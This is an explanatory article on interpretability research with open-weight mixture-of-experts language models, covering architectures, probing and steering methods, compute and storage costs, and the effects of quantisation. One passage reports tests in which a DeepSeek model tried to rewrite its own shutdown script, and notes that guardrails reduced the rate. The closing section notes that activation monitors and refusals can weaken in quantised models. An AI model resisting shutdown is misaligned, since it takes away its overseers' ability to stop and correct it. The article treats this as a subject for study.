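# Interpretability research on open-weight frontier-class language models

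## Open-weight frontier models and what their weights allow

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the quantities it computes between input and output and how these affect one another. For a language model, this requires access to its internal values while it runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their strongest models as a service. Customers send text and get text back, and only the company's staff can see what happens in between. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Whoever runs it can record and change any intermediate value.

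For a long time, only weaker models offered this access. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It outscored Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, until then the largest open model, on most of the benchmarks in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Several companies have since published frontier-class models, meaning models close in ability to the strongest of their time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they trail closed models by about four months. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, the largest of these models yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

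Researchers developed most interpretability methods on models hundreds of times smaller than open-weight frontier models. Unlike most of those smaller models, the large open models use a mixture-of-experts design, and this design affects which components researchers can study.

### One token through a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. For example, suppose DeepSeek-V3 is given the text "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of". To process the last token, "of", the model first looks up a vector of 7,168 numbers in a table with one entry for each token in its vocabulary. At this point the vector contains no information about Paris or towers. It then passes through 61 layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Finally, an output layer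 turns the vector into a score for each of roughly 128,000 possible next tokens, and "Paris" should get the highest score.

The running vector is called the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, its value at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation is any vector that the model computes while processing a token. Researchers record the residual stream more often than any other activation, because everything that passes from one layer to the next goes through it.

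Each layer has two parts. Attention comes first, and it copies information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into the current one; this is the only route by which anything about the Eiffel Tower can get to "of". A feed-forward network comes second and works on the one token alone. If h is the residual stream on entering the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

h′ = h + Attention(h, earlier tokens)

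h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

In a dense model such as Llama-3.1-405B the feed-forward part is one big network, and every token goes through all of it. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many small feed-forward networks in its place, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes the arrangement in DeepSeek-V3: shared experts process every token, and the router activates 8 out of 256 others. The router holds one vector per expert. It compares x, the rescaled residual stream of "of", with each of these vectors, turns each match into a score between 0 and 1, and keeps the eight best. The output of the routed part is then

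y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the eight chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is the vector that expert i computes from x, and gᵢ is that expert's weight, which is its score as a share of the eight scores (up to a constant). V3 has one shared expert per layer, whose output joins the sum unweighted. The other 248 experts do nothing for this token. In the next layer a new router chooses among 256 new experts. The first three layers of DeepSeek-V3 are dense, so "of" goes through 58 such choices and uses 464 routed experts on its way to "Paris".

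The choice of expert depends on load balancing as well as content. An MoE model runs efficiently only if its experts process similar numbers of tokens, so DeepSeek adds a bias to each expert's score when selecting experts and adjusts the biases during training to even out the load. A token may therefore go to an expert partly because a better-matched one was overloaded during training.

Total parameters are all the parameters a model stores, and active parameters are the ones it uses for any single token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active parameters, a ratio of about eighteen to one. In a dense model the two numbers are the same. Routing sparsity is the number of experts used per token divided by the number available in the layer. For DeepSeek-V3 this is 8/256, or about 3%. A smaller ratio means sparser routing.

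### What a researcher can do with the activations

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as whether a text is about France, from recorded activations. If a function as simple as σ(w·h + b) predicts the property well on new text, the residual stream at that layer carries the information in an easily extracted form. This does not show whether the model uses that information.

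The logit lens requires no additional training. It applies the model's own output layer to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to get a next-token prediction at that depth. At layer 40, the top token for "of" might already be "Paris", or it might be "France" or a meaningless token. A meaningless token is hard to interpret because the model's training doesn't force the middle layers to store information in a form the output layer can decode.

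Both of these methods require researchers either to decide in advance what to look for or to treat the model's vocabulary as the full list of what can be found. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to try to learn this list from the model instead. An SAE is a second network trained to approximate each activation as h ≈ b + Σ fⱼdⱼ, where the dⱼ come from a large learned set of directions and only a few of the fⱼ are nonzero. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each will correspond to something a person can name, such as mentions of Paris.

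The other methods change activations. A steering vector is a direction v that a researcher adds to the residual stream during a run, changing h to h + αv, to push the model's behaviour one way. A common way to compute v is to average the activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts and take the difference. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose the first run's answer is "Paris" and the second run's prompt is "The Colosseum stands in the city of". If copying the layer 30 vector at "of" from the first run into the same place in the second changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", then that vector was carrying the location.

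A text-only service allows none of this. Open weights also let researchers compute gradients, delete an expert, or train the model further to see what changes inside. In MoE models, they can study the router's scores, its selections and the separate expert outputs Eᵢ(x), which dense models lack. But interventions are messier in MoE models because selecting the top eight experts is an all-or-nothing step. A small change to the residual stream at layer 20 can swap one expert for another at layer 21, and the model then runs partly different weights from the ones it would have used.

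### The models and their architectures

The table's expert column gives the number of routed experts in each MoE layer, with the number of shared experts after the plus sign. The next column gives only the number of routed experts that process each token. Hidden size is the length of the residual-stream vector.

| Model (developer) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts per layer | Used per token | Layers | Hidden size | Released format | Weights out |
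|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B (Meta), dense | 405B | 405B | none | n/a | 126 | 16,384 | BF16 | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 256 + 1 | 8 | 61 | 7,168 | FP8 | Dec 2024 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 400B | 17B | 128 + 1, in every other layer | 1 | 48 | 5,120 | BF16 | April 2025 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 235B | 22B | 128 | 8 | 94 | 4,096 | BF16 | April 2025 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 1.04T | 32.6B | 384 + 1 | 8 | 61 | 7,168 | FP8 | July 2025 |
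| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117B | 5.1B | 128 | 4 | 36 | 2,880 | MXFP4 | Aug 2025 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 744B | 40B | 256 + 1 | 8 | 78 | 6,144 | BF16 | Feb 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 397B | 17B | 512 + 1 | 10 | 60 | 4,096 | BF16 | Feb 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284B | 13B | 256 + 1 | 6 | 43 | 4,096 | FP4 routed experts | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 384 + 1 | 6 | 61 | 7,168 | FP4 routed experts | April 2026 |
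| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8T | 104B | 896 + 2 | 16 | 93 | 7,168 | MXFP4 routed experts | July 2026 |

Kimi K3 has four times as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3, but their residual streams are the same width, less than half that of the older and much smaller Llama-3.1-405B. This helps researchers who train probes or look for steering vectors, because a vector in Kimi K3 has no more dimensions than one in DeepSeek-V3.

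The growth in parameters has gone into the experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes each routed expert in V4 Pro as three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters. With 384 experts in each of 61 layers, the routed experts therefore hold about 1.55 trillion parameters, 97% of the model. Each token uses one sixty-fourth of those, so a study with a few hundred similar prompts may barely use large parts of the network, a problem that dense models don't have.

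The format column gives the precision of the stored numbers: 16 bits per parameter for BF16, 8 for FP8, and 4 for FP4 and MXFP4. Precision largely determines how much hardware a model needs. It also matters for research because a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model is a slightly different model. This is mostly not a concern with Kimi K3, because Moonshot AI trained it with 4-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onwards, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. The public is therefore not missing a more precise original. The configuration file, as summarised in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, exempts the attention layers, the shared experts and the output layer from the rounding.

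The architectures of the 2025 generation are similar enough to describe as one. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) places DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 on one main line of design, with differences in shared experts and load balancing. The two largest 2026 models have changed the residual stream, a departure from that design that matters for interpretability.

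In DeepSeek V4 each token carries four vectors of the usual width, stacked into a matrix X, and the update rule becomes

X′ = B X + C F(A X)

F is the layer's ordinary computation. A blends the four vectors into the single vector that F takes as input, C spreads F's output over the four, and B mixes the four among themselves. A, B and C depend partly on the token. To keep training stable, DeepSeek-AI constrains the entries of B to be non-negative and each of its rows and columns to sum to one. Because the columns sum to one, mixing by B leaves the sum of the four vectors unchanged. The sum therefore changes only through additions, much like an ordinary residual stream with a varying weight on each layer's contribution. But each layer takes its input from the blend A X, not the sum. Anyone applying a probe or steering vector to V4 has to decide whether to read or alter the blend or the sum,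 and software that expects one vector per token does not settle this choice.

In its first three layers, V4 chooses experts using a fixed function of the token's identity instead of a learned router, so "of" goes to the same experts in every sentence. Any specialisation of these early experts in particular words is therefore a result of the model's design.

Kimi K3 also departs from plain addition, but in a different way. Its layers draw on earlier layers' residual streams through an attention score, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes as an extra channel along the depth of the model. The residual stream at layer 60 is therefore not a simple sum of everything before it. A steering vector inserted at layer 30 should reach layer 60 only to the extent that layer 60 draws on layer 30, which can vary with the text. K3's routed experts also work in a compressed space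 of 3,584 dimensions, and the model projects their combined output back up to 7,168, so an individual expert's output is not directly comparable with directions in the residual stream. Of the 93 attention layers, 69 use linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. Plotting which earlier tokens a token attends to therefore works directly only for the other 24.

New open-weight models have continued to appear since the summer. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), an October 2026 round-up, lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion total parameters and 16 billion active; Beam, from the American company Reflection, with 501 billion total and 23 billion active; and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then the top open model on one widely used ranking. The French company Mistral released Large 4 at the end of October, with a trillion parameters, 52 billion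 of them active, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 5 November, according to *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026).

The strongest models may not always be released as open weights. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires separate approvals for running a model on the company's own servers and for releasing its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the first approval will not automatically bring the second. DeepSeek says in the policy that it remains committed to open weights, partly because they allow outsiders to inspect model behaviour.

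### What developers publish and what they keep

A typical release consists of the weights, a configuration file, code to run the model and a technical report. Some developers release more. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 with key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Xiaomi released some of the environments in which it had trained MiMo-V2.6-Pro by reinforcement learning, which Brand and Lambert call rare at this scale. The technical reports can be very detailed about method. DeepSeek-AI's report on V4, for example, includes learning rates, batch sizes and the company's fixes for unstable training runs.

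The same account is vague about the training text. Its few paragraphs on the subject describe more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other material, with filters to remove machine-generated pages and a larger multilingual portion than before. It does not list the sources or break the text down by language, which makes it harder to learn why a model trained on both Chinese and English represents things the way it does.

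*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source. Anyone can download and run a model with open weights. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, enough for others to replicate the work. Almost no frontier models are open source by that standard. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that came with the data recipe the formal open-source definition requires. The closest large exception is Nvidia's Nemotron family, since Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data. The fully open families that Lambert lists (Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from Ai2, SmolLM from Hugging Face, and Marin) are far smaller. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters.

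Pythia also includes a long series of intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), which big releases such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 lack. Researchers can use these checkpoints to study how an internal mechanism forms, including whether it appears suddenly or gradually and what else changes at the same time.

Without the training data, nobody outside the company can check whether a passage the model completes correctly was in its training text, so memory and reasoning are hard to tell apart. If a probe finds that a model represents the fact that it is being tested, researchers cannot count how many descriptions of that test it had read. They also cannot remove a suspect group of documents, retrain, and see whether a behaviour goes away, although few could afford to retrain a model of this size anyway. An SAE should learn from the same kind of text as the model,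 so researchers who do not have that text must put together a substitute and hope it is similar enough.

Post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is somewhat easier to study because companies often publish several models built on the same base. *Assembly of Experts* counts six models with the V3 architecture that DeepSeek had released by the middle of 2025. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Comparing such a pair layer by layer reveals much more than studying one model alone, but it does not show which part of the training made the difference. For V4, DeepSeek-AI first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The final weights do not show which specialist a given habit came from.

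### Why study a large model directly

There is a decent case for staying with small models. They are cheap enough for a graduate student to repeat an experiment fifty times, and the fully open ones come with the data and checkpoints that the largest models lack. Models with fewer than a billion parameters also account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads among models of known size, while those above 100 billion account for 1%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

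Downloads are a poor guide to use because few people run a trillion-parameter model themselves, and most use one through a hosting company. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights. Researchers who want to understand the systems people rely on will eventually have to study those systems directly.

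Perhaps the better argument for studying frontier-class models is that small models lack some of their capabilities, and researchers cannot study how a model does something it cannot do.

DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro are useful to compare because they share a design and nearly the same training recipe, and differ mainly in size. In DeepSeek-AI's own tests, the base versions score 68.3 and 73.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 30.1 and 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. For many facts, therefore, only the larger model has a recall mechanism to examine, even though the smaller one has 284 billion parameters and is huge by the standards of most interpretability papers.

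Open weights also let researchers study the causes of worrying behaviour. In November 2026 the research group Concordia AI published tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. ChinaTechNews gives the rate as 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. Those guardrails are not part of the weights, so the 40% rate applies to the downloaded model. Researchers can record that model's activations to study what happens inside it before an attempt. They can't do this with a small model that never makes the attempt, and a small model trained to imitate the behaviour may produce it through different internal processes.

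Architecture also affects whether a smaller model can stand in for Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi-Linear-48B is one fifty-eighth the size of K3 but has nearly the same proportion of full-attention layers (7 of 27, against 24 of 93). It may well be a fair substitute for studying how work is divided between the two kinds of attention, but it is much less useful for studying routing among K3's 896 experts.

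## Memory, compute and storage needed to study activations

A researcher has to load about a trillion parameters into GPU memory before recording a single activation from Kimi K2. Running a token through the model takes comparatively little arithmetic. Storage needs vary the most, since some experiments produce a few gigabytes of activations and others would produce petabytes.

### Holding the weights

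The weights take up

memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter

with two bytes per parameter at 16 bits, one at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. The table applies this to three models and divides the result by the memory of two common Nvidia GPUs, the H100 (80 GB) and the H200 (141 GB), rounding up.

| Model | Precision | Weights | H100s (80 GB) | H200s (141 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 16-bit | 2,080 GB | 26 | 15 |
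| Kimi K2 | 8-bit | 1,040 GB | 13 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 4-bit | 520 GB | 7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16-bit | 1,342 GB | 17 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8-bit | 671 GB | 9 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4-bit | 336 GB | 5 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16-bit | 810 GB | 11 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 8-bit | 405 GB | 6 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4-bit | 203 GB | 3 | 2 |

Cloud companies often rent out H100 and H200 GPUs in machines of eight, called nodes. A node has 640 GB of GPU memory with H100s and 1,128 GB with H200s. In the 8-bit format that Moonshot AI released, Kimi K2 needs either two H100 nodes or one H200 node, where it barely fits.

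Four-bit files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts because they also store a scaling factor for each small group of weights, and because developers usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI built on Kimi K2, is a 594 GB download, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, compared with 520 GB in the table. Kimi K3 stores one scaling factor for every 32 weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits it needs at least 1.4 TB and doesn't fit on one H200 node.

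The GPUs also need memory for the KV cache, which stores some of the attention layers' results for every token so that later tokens can use them. The cache grows with the number of tokens. *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, a setup guide from the inference engine vLLM, recommends eight H200s or eight H20s. It gives a cache capacity of 715,072 tokens when each GPU holds its own copy of the cache, and 5.7 million when the eight GPUs divide the cache among themselves. Eight H100s would have only 46 GB left after loading the weights.

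### Running the model

Each weight that a token uses takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The formula gives about 65 billion operations for Kimi K2, 74 billion for DeepSeek-V3 and 810 billion for Llama-3.1-405B. At equal precision, Kimi K2 takes up 2.6 times as much memory as Llama but needs a twelfth of the arithmetic. In general, an MoE model needs a lot of memory relative to the computation it performs. The formula leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which add little computation for short prompts but a lot for very long ones.

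Researchers can't save memory by loading only the active parameters, because the next token uses different ones. If Kimi K2's routers chose 8 of 384 experts evenly and independently for each token, a 200-token prompt would use more than 98% of the experts in a layer. Related tokens often share experts, so the real figure is probably lower, but a varied set of prompts will need nearly all of them. Some software, such as KTransformers, can keep experts in the computer's main memory, which reduces the number of GPUs needed but makes the model slower.

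### Storing activations

For the residual stream, the formula is

storage = tokens × hidden size × bytes per number × layers

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a large example. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, recorded the residual stream of Kimi K2 Thinking at one layer for 3 billion tokens in order to train an SAE. At two bytes per number, this comes to

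3 × 10⁹ × 7,168 × 2 × 1 ≈ 43 TB

Goodfire reports that its stored activations take up about 33 TB on disk after compression. The text that produced them, which Goodfire estimates is about half of English Wikipedia, would fit in roughly 12 GB at four bytes per token, so the activations are about 2,750 times as large.

Recording all 61 layers would take 2.6 petabytes, or 2.0 if the other layers compressed equally well. Kimi K3 has the same hidden size but 93 layers, so its uncompressed total would be 4.0 petabytes. Llama-3.1-405B has a wider residual stream and would need 98 TB per layer, or 12.4 petabytes in all. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same width as Kimi K2 but carries four vectors per token, so keeping all four would take 172 TB per layer.

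These totals are large mainly because of the amount of text. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful SAE on a smaller model, while one the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions because it represents more concepts and finer distinctions. Activations for 50 million tokens from a model with a hidden size of 2,048 take up 0.2 TB. Goodfire's run produced 210 times as much data because it used 60 times as many tokens and the vectors were 3.5 times as wide.

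Experiments with probes need much less storage. For 10,000 labelled prompts, saving only the activations at each prompt's last token from all 61 layers of Kimi K2 takes 8.7 GB, which fits on a laptop.

### GPU hours and rental prices

Goodfire's nodes each processed 14,000 tokens per second while recording. The whole job therefore took

3 × 10⁹ ÷ 14,000 ≈ 214,000 seconds ≈ 59.5 node-hours ≈ 476 GPU-hours

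or about six hours on ten nodes.

The price depends on where one rents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised offer was $3.53. At those rates the job costs about $1,300 or $1,700. Amazon charges $47.76 an hour for a reserved node of eight H100s, or $2,800 for the job, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). H200s suit this model better because they have more memory. Figures that the investor Tomasz Tunguz published in April 2026 imply a rate of about $3.15 an hour per H200, or $1,500 for the job. These estimates exclude storage, failed runs and salaries.

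Without fast software, the job would be far more expensive. Goodfire says it would take over a year at 100 tokens per second, its example of a naive speed, though the exact figure is 347 days. If that speed required a full node, the job would cost about $183,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

Even Goodfire's speed is well below the hardware's theoretical peak. At 64 billion operations per token, 14,000 tokens per second amounts to 0.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Eight H100s or H200s have a combined peak of about 8 × 10¹⁵ at 16-bit precision, so if Goodfire used either, it reached about 11% of the peak. A cost estimate that used only the operation count and assumed peak speed would then have been too low by a factor of nine.

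A benchmark in vLLM's guide suggests that Goodfire's figure is typical for a well-optimised engine. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, eight H200s completed 1.25 to 1.57 requests per second, or 10,000 to 12,600 prompt tokens per second. They also generated 486 to 695 new tokens per second, though this does not measure generation speed alone, since the same GPUs were also reading prompts. Generation is slower because the model writes its answer one token at a time, fetching weights from memory again for each, whereas it can read all the tokens of a prompt in parallel and use each weight it fetches for many of them at once.

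Researchers studying reasoning models often want activations from text that the model itself has written. As Goodfire did, they can first generate the text, then feed it back as a prompt and record the activations on that second, faster pass.

For small studies, access to the GPUs costs more than the computing. At Goodfire's speed, 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each take six minutes. Renting a node for a 30-day month costs about $15,800 at the transaction rate, including time when the GPUs are idle while the researcher debugs code.

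### Patching sweeps and gradients

An activation patching sweep tests every layer and token position to find where a piece of information is. Each test is a separate run, so

runs = layers × positions × prompts

For 100 prompts of 50 tokens on Kimi K2, this gives 61 × 50 × 100 = 305,000 runs. Each run processes 50 tokens, for a total of 15 million. At Goodfire's speed this would take 18 minutes and cost less than $7, but at 100 tokens per second it would take 42 hours.

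The number of tokens to process grows with the square of the prompt length, because a longer prompt has more positions to test and more tokens in each run. A full sweep of a single 10,000-token transcript, such as one of the model working on a coding task, takes 610,000 runs and 6.1 billion tokens, twice as many tokens as Goodfire's whole harvest.

Software can reduce this work by reusing activations that a patch doesn't change. A patch at one layer and position can only affect later layers, at that position and the ones after it, so reuse cuts the work to about a quarter on average. Researchers can also start with a coarse sweep. Patching every fourth layer in blocks of 100 tokens takes 1,500 runs and about 18 minutes for the same transcript.

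Gradients offer a much bigger saving. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch as

effect ≈ (h_patch − h) · ∂m/∂h

where h is the original activation, h_patch is its replacement, and m is the quantity of interest, such as the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". A backward pass gives ∂m/∂h for all layers and positions at once. It needs about 2 × active parameters operations per token, the same as a forward pass. With a forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, the estimate takes three passes where the full sweep takes 610,000.

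The estimate assumes that effects are proportional to the size of the change. This assumption is less reliable in an MoE model, because a patch may switch a later token to different experts and the gradient does not reflect that. It makes sense to use the estimate to choose candidates and then test them with real patches.

Computing gradients also takes more memory, because the backward pass uses values from every layer of the forward pass. The residual stream alone takes up 0.87 MB per token in Kimi K2, or 7 GB for 8,000 tokens, and the values inside each layer add considerably more. It is common to keep only the residual stream and recompute the rest when needed, which requires another forward pass. Training the whole model further takes far more memory, since a standard optimiser needs about 16 bytes per parameter. For Kimi K2 that is 16.6 TB, or the memory of 118 H200s.

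### Training SAEs, and why single experts need more text

An SAE has one matrix that turns the activation into feature strengths and another that turns these back into an activation, so

SAE parameters ≈ 2 × hidden size × number of features

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives an idea of realistic SAE sizes. The team trained a separate SAE for every layer of seven models. The number of features in each SAE is 16 times the model's hidden size for dense models and up to 64 times for MoE models. For Kimi K2, these ratios would mean 115,000 to 459,000 features and 1.6 to 6.6 billion parameters per layer. SAEs for all 61 layers at the larger size would have 401 billion parameters, about as many as Llama-3.1-405B. There is precedent for SAEs this large relative to the model they are trained on, since the wide SAEs for Qwen3-30B have 26 billion parameters in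 total, nearly as many as the model itself.

Training takes about 6 operations per SAE parameter per token. Training one SAE for Kimi K2 on 3 billion tokens would take 15% to 62% of the arithmetic needed to run the model on the same text. Training SAEs for all 61 layers would take 9 to 38 times the arithmetic of running the model, because a single run can supply activations from every layer but each layer's SAE must be trained separately. These figures are on the high side, since software can skip the many features that are zero.

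Researchers may also want to train an SAE on the output of a single expert to learn what that expert contributes. Kimi K2 Thinking uses 8 of the 384 routed experts in each of its 60 MoE layers for each token, according to NVIDIA's model page, *Kimi-K2-Thinking*. If the load is even, each expert processes 8/384 of the tokens, or 2.1%, so Goodfire's 3 billion tokens would give each expert 62.5 million. To give one expert 3 billion, the model would have to process 144 billion tokens, which would cost about $63,000 at Goodfire's speed and $2.74 per GPU-hour. The model would have to process even more tokens for an expert that handles a rare kind of text.

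It is unclear how much text a single expert requires. Each has only 44 million parameters, and by Goodfire's rule of thumb 62.5 million tokens would be enough for a small model. But each expert's input is the full residual stream of a trillion-parameter model, which may contain far more distinctions than a small model's.

Training an SAE for every expert is infeasible at these sizes. Kimi K2 Thinking has 23,040 routed experts, and giving each an SAE with 16 times as many features as hidden dimensions would take 38 trillion parameters, more than 36 times as many as the model has. Small datasets also provide too few tokens per expert. With 300 prompts of 100 tokens each, an average expert processes only 625 tokens.

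The router's choices take much less storage than the experts' outputs. The eight expert outputs for each token take up 115 KB per layer, eight times as much as the residual stream, while the identities and weights of the eight chosen experts fit in 32 bytes. For 3 billion tokens and all 60 MoE layers, the complete routing record is 5.8 TB, less than a seventh of the storage needed for the residual stream at one layer.

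### Saving on storage and computing

The simplest way to reduce storage is to record only one layer, as Goodfire did, which cuts it by a factor of 61. This doesn't save much compute, because the model still has to run up to that layer, though the run can stop there if the output isn't needed. The larger risk is choosing the wrong layer. A probe study across all layers takes little compute and can help with the choice before activations are collected at scale.

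Another option is to store activations for only a sample of the tokens. Storing them for one token in ten reduces 43 TB to 4.3 TB, but the model still has to process every token because attention uses the whole text. Collecting activations for 3 billion sampled tokens therefore means running 30 billion tokens, which costs about $13,000. This may still be worthwhile, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a sample from ten times as much text is more varied.

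Researchers can also avoid storage by training the SAE on activations as the model produces them, then discarding them. The drawback is that each new SAE, for example one with more features, requires another run of the model unless the researcher trains them all side by side. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping Goodfire's 33 TB for two months costs about $1,300, the same as computing it again. Storing is therefore cheaper for a single layer that a team will use repeatedly over a few weeks. For all 61 layers, storage would cost $40,000 a month while the run would still cost about $1,300, so computing activations as needed is much cheaper.

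### Whether lower precision changes the findings

Rounding the weights to fewer bits, known as quantisation, saves the most GPU memory. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking, like Kimi K3, to work with 4-bit weights, and the benchmark scores on NVIDIA's page all come from the 4-bit version. Rounding is a greater concern when researchers compress a model released at 16 bits, such as Llama-3.1-405B or GLM-5, or apply a probe trained on the original model to a compressed copy.

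Probes trained on a model seem to work almost as well on quantised copies of it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect four properties, including harmful requests and private information, then applied them unchanged to quantised copies. Duan measured their performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Across 840 combinations of model, layer, property and format, the median drop in AUC was between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the type of quantisation. Only 1.9% of probes lost 0.05 or more, compared with between 43% and 54% after fine-tuning.

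If quantisation shifts all of a probe's scores by the same amount, the AUC stays the same because the scores keep their order, but a fixed alarm threshold is now in the wrong place. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) gives an artificial example in which such a shift left AUC unchanged while accuracy fell from 73.5% to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered most of the lost accuracy, so it is sensible to recalibrate a probe on the quantised model even if its AUC looks fine.

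Steering vectors also keep most of their effect in quantised models. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) computed vectors separately at 16 bits, at 8 bits (INT8) and in a 4-bit format called NF4, for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity with the 16-bit vector, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits. Steering towards positive or negative sentiment still worked. It reduced mathematical accuracy by about as much at 8 bits as at 16, but the 4-bit result was too noisy to support a conclusion. Quantisation alone did more damage in one case, lowering the unsteered Mistral model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 54.5% to 36.5% at 4 bits.

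*One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports a similar result for toxicity. NF4 quantization shifted average activations by 7% to 11% of their length and INT8 by 2% to 3%, but steering still worked with both. A more elaborate steering method also continued to outperform a simple difference-of-means vector.

High cosine similarities are weaker evidence than they look. Two estimates of the same direction from different examples never agree perfectly, even within one model. Varshney gives their expected similarity as

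cos ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

where n is the number of examples per class, which the researcher splits into two halves to get the two estimates, d is the hidden size, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within a class. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 examples per class, this came to between 0.978 and 0.994 depending on the layer. Without such a baseline, nobody can tell whether a similarity of 0.98 reflects a change in the model or just too few examples. If ρ stayed the same in a model as wide as Kimi K2, the best of those baselines would drop to 0.971, so studies of large models may need more examples.

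Varshney then applied this test to the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. At 8 bits its similarity with the original was 0.9999, and the test detected no change. At 4 bits the similarity was 0.965, while two estimates within the 4-bit model had an average similarity of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the direction had turned by about 15 degrees. This change is modest in practice, because adding the old vector to the 4-bit model still gives 96% of the intended push along the new direction, plus a perpendicular push about a quarter as large as the vector.

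SAE features look much more fragile. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) applied existing SAEs to the original and quantised versions of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and counted a feature as surviving if its strength across the same tokens had a correlation above 0.9 between the two versions. At 8 bits, 98% to 99% of features survived, compared with 51% to 62% at 6 bits and 12% to 15% at 4 bits. The usual quality check, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not reveal this damage. At 7 bits, Gemma's predictions got slightly better even though 19% of its features fell below the threshold. Features that sometimes activate strongly were the most likely to survive.

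The 4-bit figures probably overstate the danger for carefully quantised models. Duan used simple rounding with one scaling factor for each output of a weight matrix, whereas formats like Kimi K3's have one for every 32 weights. At 4 bits, this rounding also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 46% in Gemma and 371% in Pythia, making both models too inaccurate to deploy. The 6-bit Gemma result is more worrying, because half of the features failed the test even though perplexity rose by only 4%.

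A model's behaviour may also have changed even if a probe still works. Varshney cites tests by Sahil Kadadekar in which 4-bit models refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often, although the general quality of their output did not decline much. In those tests, probes were poor at detecting the damage.

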